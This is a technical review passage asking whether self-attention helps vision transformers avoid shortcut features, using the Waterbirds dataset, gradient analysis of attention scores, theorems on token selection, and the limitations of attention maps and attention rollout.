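# Self-attention, spatial focus and shortcut learning in vision transformers

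## Shortcut features, vision transformers and the proposed link between them

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures. The labels do not specify which part of the picture justifies them. If most training photographs of cows also show grass, a network that detects grass will label most of the cows correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically. In one of the paper's examples, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new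 hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the grass in photos of cows. A core feature is part of what the label names, such as the cow's head. Papers in this field also call shortcut features "spurious" or "environmental", and core features "intended" or "invariant".

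Convolutional networks (CNNs) analyse an image with small filters that slide across it. Vision transformers (ViTs) divide the image into patches, which exchange information through a mechanism called self-attention. Some researchers have proposed that self-attention directs a ViT towards the part of the image that determines the label, and that ViTs therefore rely less on shortcuts than CNNs do.

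### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the evidence comes from one artificial dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The birds come from a collection that records each bird's species and exact outline. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) are labelled "waterbird", and every other species is labelled "landbird". The backgrounds come from a separate collection of scenes, with ocean or natural lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The background is the shortcut feature and the bird contains the core features, and the experimenters know which pixels belong to the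 bird and which to the background.

The label and background define four groups. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on reducing shortcut reliance, lists their sizes. The table's last column gives the score of an imaginary classifier that uses only the background and outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
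|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

On the training set, this classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, and the other 240 wrong. Answering "landbird" every time would score 76.8%, so using the background adds about 18 points. The classifier's average accuracy is close to that of one that recognises birds perfectly, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever combination of label and background it handles worst, is 0%.

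In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues put equal numbers of each kind of bird on the two backgrounds so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. The background-only rule gets 50% of these images right. But they weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average test accuracy, which raises the rule's score to 95%. A model can therefore average in the nineties on Waterbirds while relying entirely on the background.

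Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group, although it had fitted every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, close to what the background-only rule would score.

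A network can learn to recognise birds and still have a low worst-group score. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million labelled photographs), trained them further on their own versions of Waterbirds, and tested them on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey. With the usual 95% pairing, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey. With a 100% pairing, where training contained no exceptions, it was 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey. So the networks could tell the birds apart, but the background often outweighed the bird when the two conflicted. At least on this dataset, shortcut reliance depends largely on how heavily the network weights each feature in its final decision. Self-attention is therefore an interesting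 candidate for reducing it, because its function is to weight parts of an image.

### How a convolutional network processes an image

A convolutional layer applies a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. At each position, a 3 by 3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by its nine weights and adds the products to produce one value in a new grid. Each output is local, meaning it depends only on a small neighbourhood. Because the layer shares the same weights across all positions, a filter that responds to the edge of a beak does so wherever the beak is. If the beak moves, the response moves with it, a property called translation equivariance.

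In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect that unit. The field grows linearly with the number of layers, and multiplicatively when the network subsamples, for example by keeping only every second position. With 3 by 3 filters and no subsampling, each layer adds two pixels to the width, so 20 layers give a field 41 pixels wide.

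Most pixels in that field have little influence on the output, however, because those near the edge affect it along far fewer paths through the layers than those near the centre. Luo and colleagues proved that in simplified networks the influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve, whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. For the 20-layer stack with all weights equal, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. Subsampling enlarges this effective field considerably, which is one reason practical networks use it.

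A convolutional network can still rely on the background. A ResNet-50 averages its last grid of features over all positions before classifying the image, so detecting rippled water can count towards the label as readily as detecting a beak.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible.

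The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues normally used a resolution of 384 by 384 pixels for fine-tuning (retraining a pre-trained model on a new task). At that resolution, 16-pixel patches form a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 patches. Using patches instead of pixels reduces computation, because self-attention compares every element with every other, and the 147,456 pixels in an image of this size would form more than 21 billion pairs.

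Each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length, the patch's token. Self-attention itself does not account for the order of the tokens, so the model adds a position embedding to each one, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. It also places a class token, which corresponds to no patch, in front of the others, bringing the total to 577. The model predicts the label from the class token's value after the last layer, though some later vision transformers average the patch tokens instead.

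In a self-attention layer, every token collects information from all 577, itself included. The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of token i and the key of token j together determine how much token i takes from token j, and the value of token j is what it takes. The share is the attention weight:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

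Here q_i · k_j is the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when they have large magnitudes and point in similar directions. Each vector has d entries, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens m. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j A_ij v_j.

The softmax function turns scores into shares. For three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every share is positive, even when the score is strongly negative, and the shares always add up to 1, so a token can take a larger share from one patch only by taking a smaller share from others. When researchers write that one token "attends to" another, they mean only that the first token's share from the second is large.

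A layer has several heads, which run this calculation in parallel, each with its own matrices. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, has 12 heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 entries. The layer combines the heads' outputs and adds the result to its input tokens; a small network then processes each token separately. After 12 such layers, a linear classifier computes the label from the class token. ViT-Base therefore produces 144 tables of attention weights for one image, each 577 by 577, and anyone describing where "the attention" falls has to select from these tables or combine them.

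In 2021 Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues stressed in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that attention weights depend on the content of the image, whereas a trained convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. Attention also differs from convolution in its reach, since a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the first layer.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far across an image the attention heads of trained vision transformers attend. For each head, they computed the average distance between a patch and the locations it attends to, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended mostly to nearby locations while others attended across the image. In the highest layers, every head attended widely. The effective receptive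 fields of ResNets grew gradually with depth, while those of vision transformers became much more global about halfway through the network.

### The four claims in the proposal

Because its weights depend on content, self-attention might help a model avoid shortcuts. If most of the weight goes to the bird in an image, little information about the water behind it may reach the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already remarked, citing sample images, that their model attends to regions relevant for classification. Naseer and colleagues credited the flexible receptive field of self-attention with making transformers robust when parts of an image are missing. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the idea to shortcuts. They found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks on Waterbirds after large-scale pre-training,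 but less robust after pre-training on ImageNet alone. They concluded that self-attention plays a crucial role in guiding the model to the locations that matter for the label. The journal version, published under the same title (Ghosal and Li, 2023), kept that conclusion.

The proposal bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

1. Attention concentrates on the region that determines the label. On Waterbirds this means that the large weights fall on patches of bird. Anyone with the bird's outline can check it, once they have settled which of the many tables of weights to look at.

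2. The prediction depends on what the model attends to. This does not follow from a map that lights up on the bird. An attention weight sets the share of a value vector that gets through, and a small share of a large vector can matter more than a large share of a small one. The direct test is to alter or remove patches and measure how the output changes.

3. This selectivity lowers reliance on shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy can show that a model is robust, but it cannot show why. A model might owe its robustness to the amount of pre-training data, with the tidy attention pattern as a by-product.

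4. Convolutional networks lack the advantage. A convolutional network can also learn filters that respond to beaks, and a final layer that gives little weight to water. Supporting this claim takes a comparison between models that differ in architecture and in as little else as possible, which is harder to arrange than it sounds, because the two families usually come with different sizes and training recipes.

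### The opposite expectation

One could equally expect vision transformers to be more prone to shortcut learning. Before reporting their results, Ghosal and colleagues set out the argument that connecting every patch to every other may make a shortcut easier to capture, and that a vision transformer has a weaker inductive bias to restrain it. An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions built into the architecture before training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that convolution builds locality, two-dimensional neighbourhoods and translation equivariance into every layer. A vision transformer has hand-designed two-dimensional structure only in the way the image is cut into patches and the way position embeddings are adapted to a new resolution. The model has to learn all other spatial relations between patches from data.

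This hurts performance when training data are limited. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a vision transformer pre-trained on 9 million images did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar compute, but did better with 90 million or more. Raghu and colleagues found that large vision transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and also performed much worse. A model with fewer built-in preferences learns more of its solution from the training data, and the Waterbirds training data contain a shortcut that predicts the label very well.

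Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of a missing bias leading to a shortcut. They trained a small fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below, to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. They note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. A vision transformer could take it, at least in principle, because its position embeddings encode the location of each image patch.

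The toy case may not carry over well to Waterbirds. The water behind a bird is a texture that fills much of the picture, and small filters easily detect textures wherever they occur. The built-in biases of convolution make it harder for a network to exploit position, but they do not obviously prevent it from relying on background texture.

The disagreement is unresolved. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) start from the premise that standard vision transformers often spread attention over the background and pick up spurious cues there. They show images that a small vision transformer classified correctly with very high confidence while attending to the background or another shortcut. These images are illustrations, so they show that this happens but don't measure how often.

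The attention formula supports neither expectation, since no term in it refers to objects. Whether a patch of bird or a patch of water gets more weight depends on the learned query and key matrices, which training adjusts to reduce errors on the labels. In 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does.

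## What training teaches attention weights to select

Training changes a vision transformer's attention weights only through the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. A short calculation shows that a patch gains weight if increasing its weight would lower the loss more than increasing the weights of other patches would.

### How the loss changes an attention score

In an attention head, a token such as the class token collects information from the image patches. For patch i, s_i is the score that enters the softmax, a_i is the resulting attention weight and v_i is the value vector. The head's output for that token is o = Σ_i a_i v_i.

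Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to o. If o moves by a small vector Δ, the loss changes by g · Δ. Adding a little more of patch i's value v_i to o therefore changes the loss in proportion to g · v_i, and lowers it when g · v_i is negative.

Because the weights must add up to 1, raising one score affects all of them. It raises a_i at the rate a_i(1 − a_i) and lowers every other weight a_j at the rate a_i a_j. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

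∂L/∂s_i = a_i(1 − a_i) g · v_i − Σ_{j≠i} a_i a_j g · v_j = a_i g · (v_i − o)

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a score rises when g · v_i is lower than g · o, meaning the patch lowers the loss more than the weighted average patch does. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same formula and call the difference from the average an "advantage". *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) also derives it and matches it to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when its reward is above average.

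Suppose an image has two patches, one background and one bird, each with weight 0.5. The background patch has g · v = −2 and the bird patch has g · v = −1, so both help, and the average is −1.5. The gradient on the background score is 0.5 × (−2 + 1.5) = −0.25, and on the bird score it is 0.5 × (−1 + 1.5) = +0.25. The first two rows of the table show one step of size 1. The last two show an image whose background points to the wrong label, so the background's g · v is +2.

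| Image | Patch | g · v | Change in score | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background fits the label | Background | −2 | +0.25 | 0.62 |
| Background fits the label | Bird | −1 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| Background misleads | Background | +2 | −0.75 | 0.18 |
| Background misleads | Bird | −1 | +0.75 | 0.82 |

In the first image, the bird patch loses attention weight even though it would help the model reach the right answer, because the background would help more.

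The example assumes that training can set the scores directly for each image. A real model computes them with query and key matrices that all images share, so an update that raises the score of water in one image tends to raise it in others too.

In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, each step also moves a patch's value in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the patch's attention weight. After the first step in the example, the background's value would move about 1.6 times as far as the bird's (0.62/0.38). That increases the background's advantage, which raises its score further. They describe this as a feedback loop, so a small early lead can grow.

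Which patch attention favours early in training depends on what the model can already extract from each one. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) studied this in models that translate words. At first, while attention is still spread evenly, the model learns which input words tend to occur with which output words. Attention then shifts to the input words whose translation the model already knows. On training data built to make these pairings hard to learn, attention failed to develop, and the model could not even learn to copy its input. If the same order holds for images, attention will first favour whatever feature the model learns to use first. On Waterbirds that could well be the background, which dominated the predictions of Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 after one pass through the data. This may not hold for a pre-trained model that already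 represents birds well.

### Whether 5% of exceptions are enough

On Waterbirds, if the background is the more useful patch, 95% of the training images push attention towards it and 5% push attention away. With the numbers in the table, the background's score rises by 0.5 relative to the bird's in a majority image and falls by 1.5 in a minority image. The average change is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.5 = +0.40, so attention shifts towards the background overall.

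This holds only while the gradients on the two kinds of image are equally large. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, g is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. As the model comes to rely on the background, this probability falls on majority images and rises on minority ones. In the example, the average push reverses once the probability on majority images falls below about 16% of the probability on minority images (0.075 divided by 0.475). If it is 0.9 on minority images, the reversal comes when it drops below 0.14 on majority images.

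The reversal may come too late to have much effect. With two patches, the change in the gap between their scores is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the background's weight. At a weight of 0.95, a minority image changes the gap about a fifth as much as at 0.5.

The model may also fit the exceptions without learning to attend to the bird in general. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained ResNet-50 similarly fitted every training image but did badly on the rare groups at test time. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) analyses how attention can memorise examples in a comparable way. Attention moves steadily to the token that carries the class information when the example is correctly labelled. Training on a mislabelled example has two stages, and in the second the model fits the wrong label by selecting a different token. A waterbird in a forest closely resembles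 a mislabelled landbird for a model that has learned to rely on backgrounds, and the model could memorise the picture using some incidental patch.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes the minority share most precisely, although for a two-layer network without attention. The label depends on whether two input coordinates have equal or opposite signs, so the network can learn it only by combining them. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are noise. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast.

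If λ shrinks quickly enough as the number of coordinates grows, the shortcut provably still dominates after about as many training steps as the network would need to learn the core feature without a shortcut. Accuracy then approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples.

The evidence for a fixed λ comes from simulations and a simplified model of a single neuron. In the simplified model, the shortcut grows until its contribution to the output reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 5% this is 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence. At that point the majority examples (95% of the data, each with an error of 0.05) push the shortcut up exactly as hard as the minority examples (5% of the data, each with an error of 0.95) push it down. But both groups still push the core feature up, at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.28 for λ = 5% and 0.09 for λ = 1%. If the core feature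 starts at a strength of 0.01, it catches up with the shortcut after about 18 units of training time for λ = 5% and 59 for λ = 1%.

So even in this simplified model, the percentage needed depends on how long training lasts and how weak the core feature is at the start. The shortcut also remains after the core feature catches up. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, some neurons came to represent the core feature when λ was large enough, while others kept the shortcut. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already found the same split in experiments. They also found that simpler or more strongly correlated shortcuts slow the learning of core features.

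### A proof that attention finds the label-relevant patches

*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, training concentrates attention on the patches that determine the label. This result appears to support the proposal directly.

In their data model, every image consists of tokens, and each token is a noisy copy of one of M patterns. Two of the patterns are discriminative, and the other M − 2 do not affect the label. The label is decided by majority vote, so it is +1 if the image contains more copies of the first discriminative pattern than of the second, and −1 if it contains fewer. Copies of the more common discriminative pattern are called "label-relevant" tokens, and copies of the less common one are called "confusion" tokens. For a bird classifier, the two discriminative patterns could be waterbird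 parts and landbird parts, and the others could be sky, water and trees.

The network has one single-head self-attention layer followed by a small two-layer network. It averages the outputs over all tokens instead of using a class token. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using a small batch of examples at a time, trains the queries, keys, values and hidden layer, while the output layer stays fixed.

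The theorem's main assumption is that training starts from a model that can already tell the patterns apart. The initial value matrix must map the M patterns to nearly perpendicular vectors, with an error of at most σ. The initial query and key matrices must do the same with an error of at most δ, and each discriminative pattern's query must point in nearly the same direction as its key. Li and colleagues say that these matrices come from a pre-trained model.

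Label-relevant tokens must also outnumber confusion tokens by some margin. If α* and α# are their average shares of the image and τ is the level of token noise, the condition is

α* ≥ α# / (e^−(δ+τ) (1 − σ − τ))

For δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and no noise, label-relevant tokens must be about 1.36 times as common as confusion tokens.

If the hidden layer is also wide enough, there is a probability of at least 0.99 that the trained model classifies new images from the same source without error. The number of training images sufficient for this grows roughly as 1/α*² when σ and τ are small, so halving the share of label-relevant tokens quadruples it. If the query and key matrices stay frozen at their initial values, the sufficient number grows roughly as 1/α*⁴, and halving the share multiplies it by sixteen. Both numbers are upper bounds on what is needed, so fewer images might be enough. Li and colleagues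 acknowledge that this makes the comparison less than rigorous, but they consider it fair because they derived both bounds in the same way.

They also proved that the total attention weight on label-relevant tokens rises to nearly 1 during training, whichever token is the query. Gradient descent lengthens the queries and keys of the discriminative patterns and leaves those of the other patterns nearly unchanged. The score formula makes this plausible. The value of a patch showing part of a waterbird consistently helps lower the loss, but the value of a sky patch that appears equally often with both labels lowers the loss on some images and raises it on about as many others, so the updates to the sky patch's score largely cancel.

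Their synthetic experiments agree with the theory. They used five patterns and ran 20 trials for each combination of α* and number of training images. The number of images needed for success grew almost linearly with 1/α*², and with 1/α*⁴ when they froze the queries and keys. In another experiment, where half the tokens in each image were label-relevant and 5% were confusion tokens, the attention weight on the label-relevant tokens rose to nearly 1 during training.

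The paper calls the network with frozen queries and keys a three-layer CNN, but this network has no sliding filters and so shares little with a ResNet. The experiment shows the benefit of training attention rather than leaving it fixed, and provides little evidence about convolutional networks.

### When a background pattern correlates with the label

The theorem covers patterns that do not affect the label. Water does not affect whether a bird is a waterbird, but gradient descent responds to correlations in the training data, whatever caused them. If water appears in 95% of waterbird images and 5% of landbird images, the training updates to its score no longer cancel, and there is no reason to expect its queries and keys to stay nearly unchanged. The theorem's guarantee also applies only to new images from the same source as the training images, whereas a shortcut causes errors when the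 source changes.

The theorem also does not require the discriminative patterns to be objects. If someone labelled pictures by their background, water and forest would be the discriminative patterns, and the same proof would show that attention concentrates on them.

Li and colleagues discuss spurious correlations and propose deleting tokens as the remedy. To test this, they took small photographs of birds and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and pasted them onto larger backgrounds that were either pictures of plants or blank. In the training data, 90% of the birds and 10% of the aeroplanes had a plant background, while in the test data half of each class did. A classifier that relied only on the presence of plants would therefore get 90% of the training images right and 50% of the test images. They trained a vision transformer with five blocks of four heads each, starting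 from one of two pre-trained models, and removed varying numbers of background tokens.

Test accuracy rose with both starting models as they removed more of the background, and it was higher with the model pre-trained on more varied data. If attention had already learned to ignore the plants, removing them should have made little difference. The result suggests that attention alone did not solve the problem, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured accuracy, not where attention went. Some of the gain may also have come from the larger share of useful tokens. Removing background tokens also raised accuracy in their ten-class experiment, where the backgrounds were random.

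Later theorems relax some of these assumptions, but mostly still assume that tokens divide cleanly into relevant and irrelevant. *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) does not need a favourable starting point. It shows that a one-layer transformer trained with weights initialised at zero finds the one group of variables that determines the label. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) allows wrong labels in the training data, but its images contain a signal token and noise tokens, with no background that predicts the label.

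Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, come closer to the Waterbirds case. They study a one-layer text classifier. For each word, they count its occurrences in positively labelled texts, subtract its occurrences in negatively labelled ones, and divide by the total number of words. They prove that the first training step moves the word's vector towards the output direction by an amount proportional to this figure. The result holds for any dataset, including one with shortcuts.

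The count would favour large backgrounds if it were applied to images. Suppose there are equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and water fills ten patches in 95% of waterbird images and 5% of landbird images. A webbed foot fills two patches in every waterbird image and none in landbird images. The net count per image is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) × 10 = 4.5 for water and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the foot. The first step would therefore move the water vector 4.5 times as far, although the foot is the more reliable cue. This is only a rough guide, because real patches vary continuously and don't come from a fixed vocabulary as words do.

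Wu and colleagues' theorem about the rest of training again assumes that each text has one perfectly predictive word and that all others are irrelevant. For their experiments, they generated texts containing words of eight levels of reliability, from 55% to 98%, and trained the model until it converged. More reliable words tended to get higher attention scores. For comparison, 85% of the Waterbirds training images with a water background show waterbirds, and 98% of those with a land background show landbirds. A perfectly reliable bird feature should get a higher attention score than either background if it is equally easy to learn, but the backgrounds would still attract attention. Wu and colleagues note that their theory describes word frequencies and not causal structure.

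One earlier analysis seems to favour the proposal, but it relies on an assumption that Waterbirds doesn't meet. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that predicts the next word. It proves that attention moves towards words that occur with only one target and away from words that occur with several. Water appears behind both kinds of bird, so by this definition it should lose attention. However, the proof assumes extremely long sequences, in which each word's share settles at its average for the target. The equivalent in Waterbirds would be for every waterbird picture to contain the same mixture of 95% water and 5% land. In the real dataset, most waterbird pictures have no land behind the bird, and some have only land.

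Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, tested a shortcut in a one-layer, single-head transformer. Each input is a sequence of vectors, and the model has to find the one that holds the correct answer out of ten possibilities. That vector always differs statistically from the others. In about half of the samples, it also contains a near-copy of one fixed vector, which is easier to detect. Many models learned to detect only the fixed vector. They reached 50–80% accuracy in training and 20–40% on the test set, whereas models that learned the general rule exceeded 90% on both.

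In a common failure, the shortcut token's key grew longer during training, which raised its attention weight. This reduced the other tokens' weights, and the model learned less from them because the gradient on a score is proportional to its weight. Govindarajan and colleagues propose rescaling all keys to the same length. Models trained this way learned the general rule in 58% of runs across all training settings, more often than models with standard attention. The shortcut in this task is missing from half of the samples and never points to the wrong answer. Training on the minority images in Waterbirds pushes attention away from the shortcut more actively, but these images make up only 5% of the data.

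Concentrated attention can also arise when no patch is more relevant than another. In a classification experiment in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), every token is enough to identify the label, so a model could succeed however it spread its attention. The paper's theory predicts that training still concentrates attention on a few tokens. In a model with one layer and one head, changing a single token could easily reverse the model's prediction.

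*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) includes an experiment with a ViT-Base trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the training data). The class token's attention, averaged over 12 heads, was spread out at first and gradually narrowed to a few salient patches. The softmax can produce this narrowing even when patches don't differ in relevance, so the result is consistent with attention finding the object but doesn't establish it. In the 2026 experiment, single tokens gradually lost the ability to reverse the prediction as the number of heads and layers increased, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. A sharp pattern in one of ViT-Base's 144 heads therefore reveals little about what the others select.

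## How an attention map is computed and what it leaves out

Researchers can turn ViT-Base's 144 tables of attention weights into a single picture in several ways. The table below lists the three main kinds of map for transformers, together with Grad-CAM, the usual map for convolutional networks.

| Map | What goes in | What the score of a patch estimates | Depends on the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
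| Last-layer attention | The class token's attention weights in the last layer | Share of the class token's input in that layer that comes from the patch's token | No |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights from every layer | Share of the final class token that originated in the patch | No |
| Relevance map | Signals from every layer, including gradients of a class score | Evidence in the patch for that class | Yes |
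| Grad-CAM | Features of the last convolutional layer and gradients of a class score | Evidence at that position for that class | Yes |

### Attention in the last layer

The simplest map comes from the class token's row in a last-layer table. The row holds one weight for each patch, plus the weight that the class token gives itself, which the map omits. Researchers arrange the patch weights in the same grid as the patches and enlarge the grid to overlay the image. Each of the 12 heads produces its own map, and researchers either show the maps separately or average them. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's output, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same map for the class "cat" as for the class "dog".

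By the last layer, however, every token has collected information from other tokens several times. A large weight on the token at the bird's position could mean that the class token is receiving information about the water, if the bird's token picked it up in an earlier layer.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. They developed it for text models. Rollout first averages the heads of layer l into one table, W_l. Each layer adds the result of attention to the tokens it received, through what is called a skip connection, so every token also keeps its previous content. Rollout represents this by mixing in the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

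A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

It then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

Information can travel from a patch to the class token along many paths, for example by staying in its own token for two layers and moving in the third. The product R multiplies the weights along each path and sums the results over all paths. The class token's row of R is the attention map.

The table describes a transformer with two layers, one head and three tokens: the class token, a bird patch and a water patch. Each row gives one token's attention weights in the order class, bird, water. In the second layer, only the class token's row matters.

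| Layer | Receiving token | Attention weights | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 1 | Bird | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| 1 | Water | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| 2 | Class | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The rollout scores are

- bird: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.31
- water: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.29

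and the remaining 0.40 belongs to the class token's own starting content. Last-layer attention gives the bird three times the weight of the water (0.6 against 0.2). Rollout puts them almost level, because the bird's token drew heavily on the water in the first layer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a pre-trained model for judging the sentiment of film reviews, they compared raw weights and rollout with input gradients instead, and neither correlation exceeded 0.13. They warned that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

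### What the weights omit

A token passes on its value vector, but rollout is computed as if it passed on a copy of itself. Suppose the value matrices in the example turn the bird patch's content into zero and pass on everything else unchanged. The attention weights can stay the same because queries and keys have their own matrices, provided that the second layer's queries and keys depend only on parts of the tokens that the first layer does not alter. Every path from the bird patch to the class token includes at least one attention step, so nothing from the bird patch now reaches the class token. Last-layer attention still gives the bird patch 0.6, and rollout still gives it 0.31, more than it gives the other patch.

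Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each weighted vector in BERT, a trained language model. The marker that separates two passages received very large attention weights but contributed little, because the vectors those weights multiplied were short. The larger the weight on this marker, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69).

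In vision transformers, some tokens, called attention sinks, draw a disproportionate share of attention from many others. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that one group of these tokens in DINOv2-G, a large pre-trained model, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Setting the values of such tokens to zero in pre-trained models hardly changed the final patch representations. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token. Setting those values to zero did change the representations. An attention map shows both groups as bright spots. In several vision-language models, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that attention sinks took 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output, measured by vector length.

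The direction of a value vector also matters. A long vector has no effect on the prediction if the later layers ignore its direction, and it can lower the predicted class's score. Because attention weights are always positive, a forest patch that lowers the "waterbird" score can look just as bright as a beak that raises it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout can even add up contributions that cancel each other in the model.

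Attention maps also leave out the feed-forward network, which processes each token after attention. This network cannot move information between positions, but it can amplify or suppress what a token has collected. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) measured this in language models and found that the feed-forward network affects how the inputs combine in a token.

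The constant 0.5 in rollout is a guess about how much of its old content a token keeps at each layer. Raghu and colleagues measured this in a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet by comparing the size of the skip connection's contribution with the size of the layer's. In the first half of the network, the class token mostly kept its old content while the patch tokens took in much new content. In the second half, the pattern reversed. Rollout therefore probably overstates what the class token collects in early layers and understates what it collects in late ones.

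### How far tokens mix

In the worked example, more than half of the bird token's attention in the first layer went to the water. Whether this happens in practice depends on how well real tokens preserve the content of their own patch. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reported that tokens in language models mix heavily, but that one can usually still work out which input word a token in a deep layer came from.

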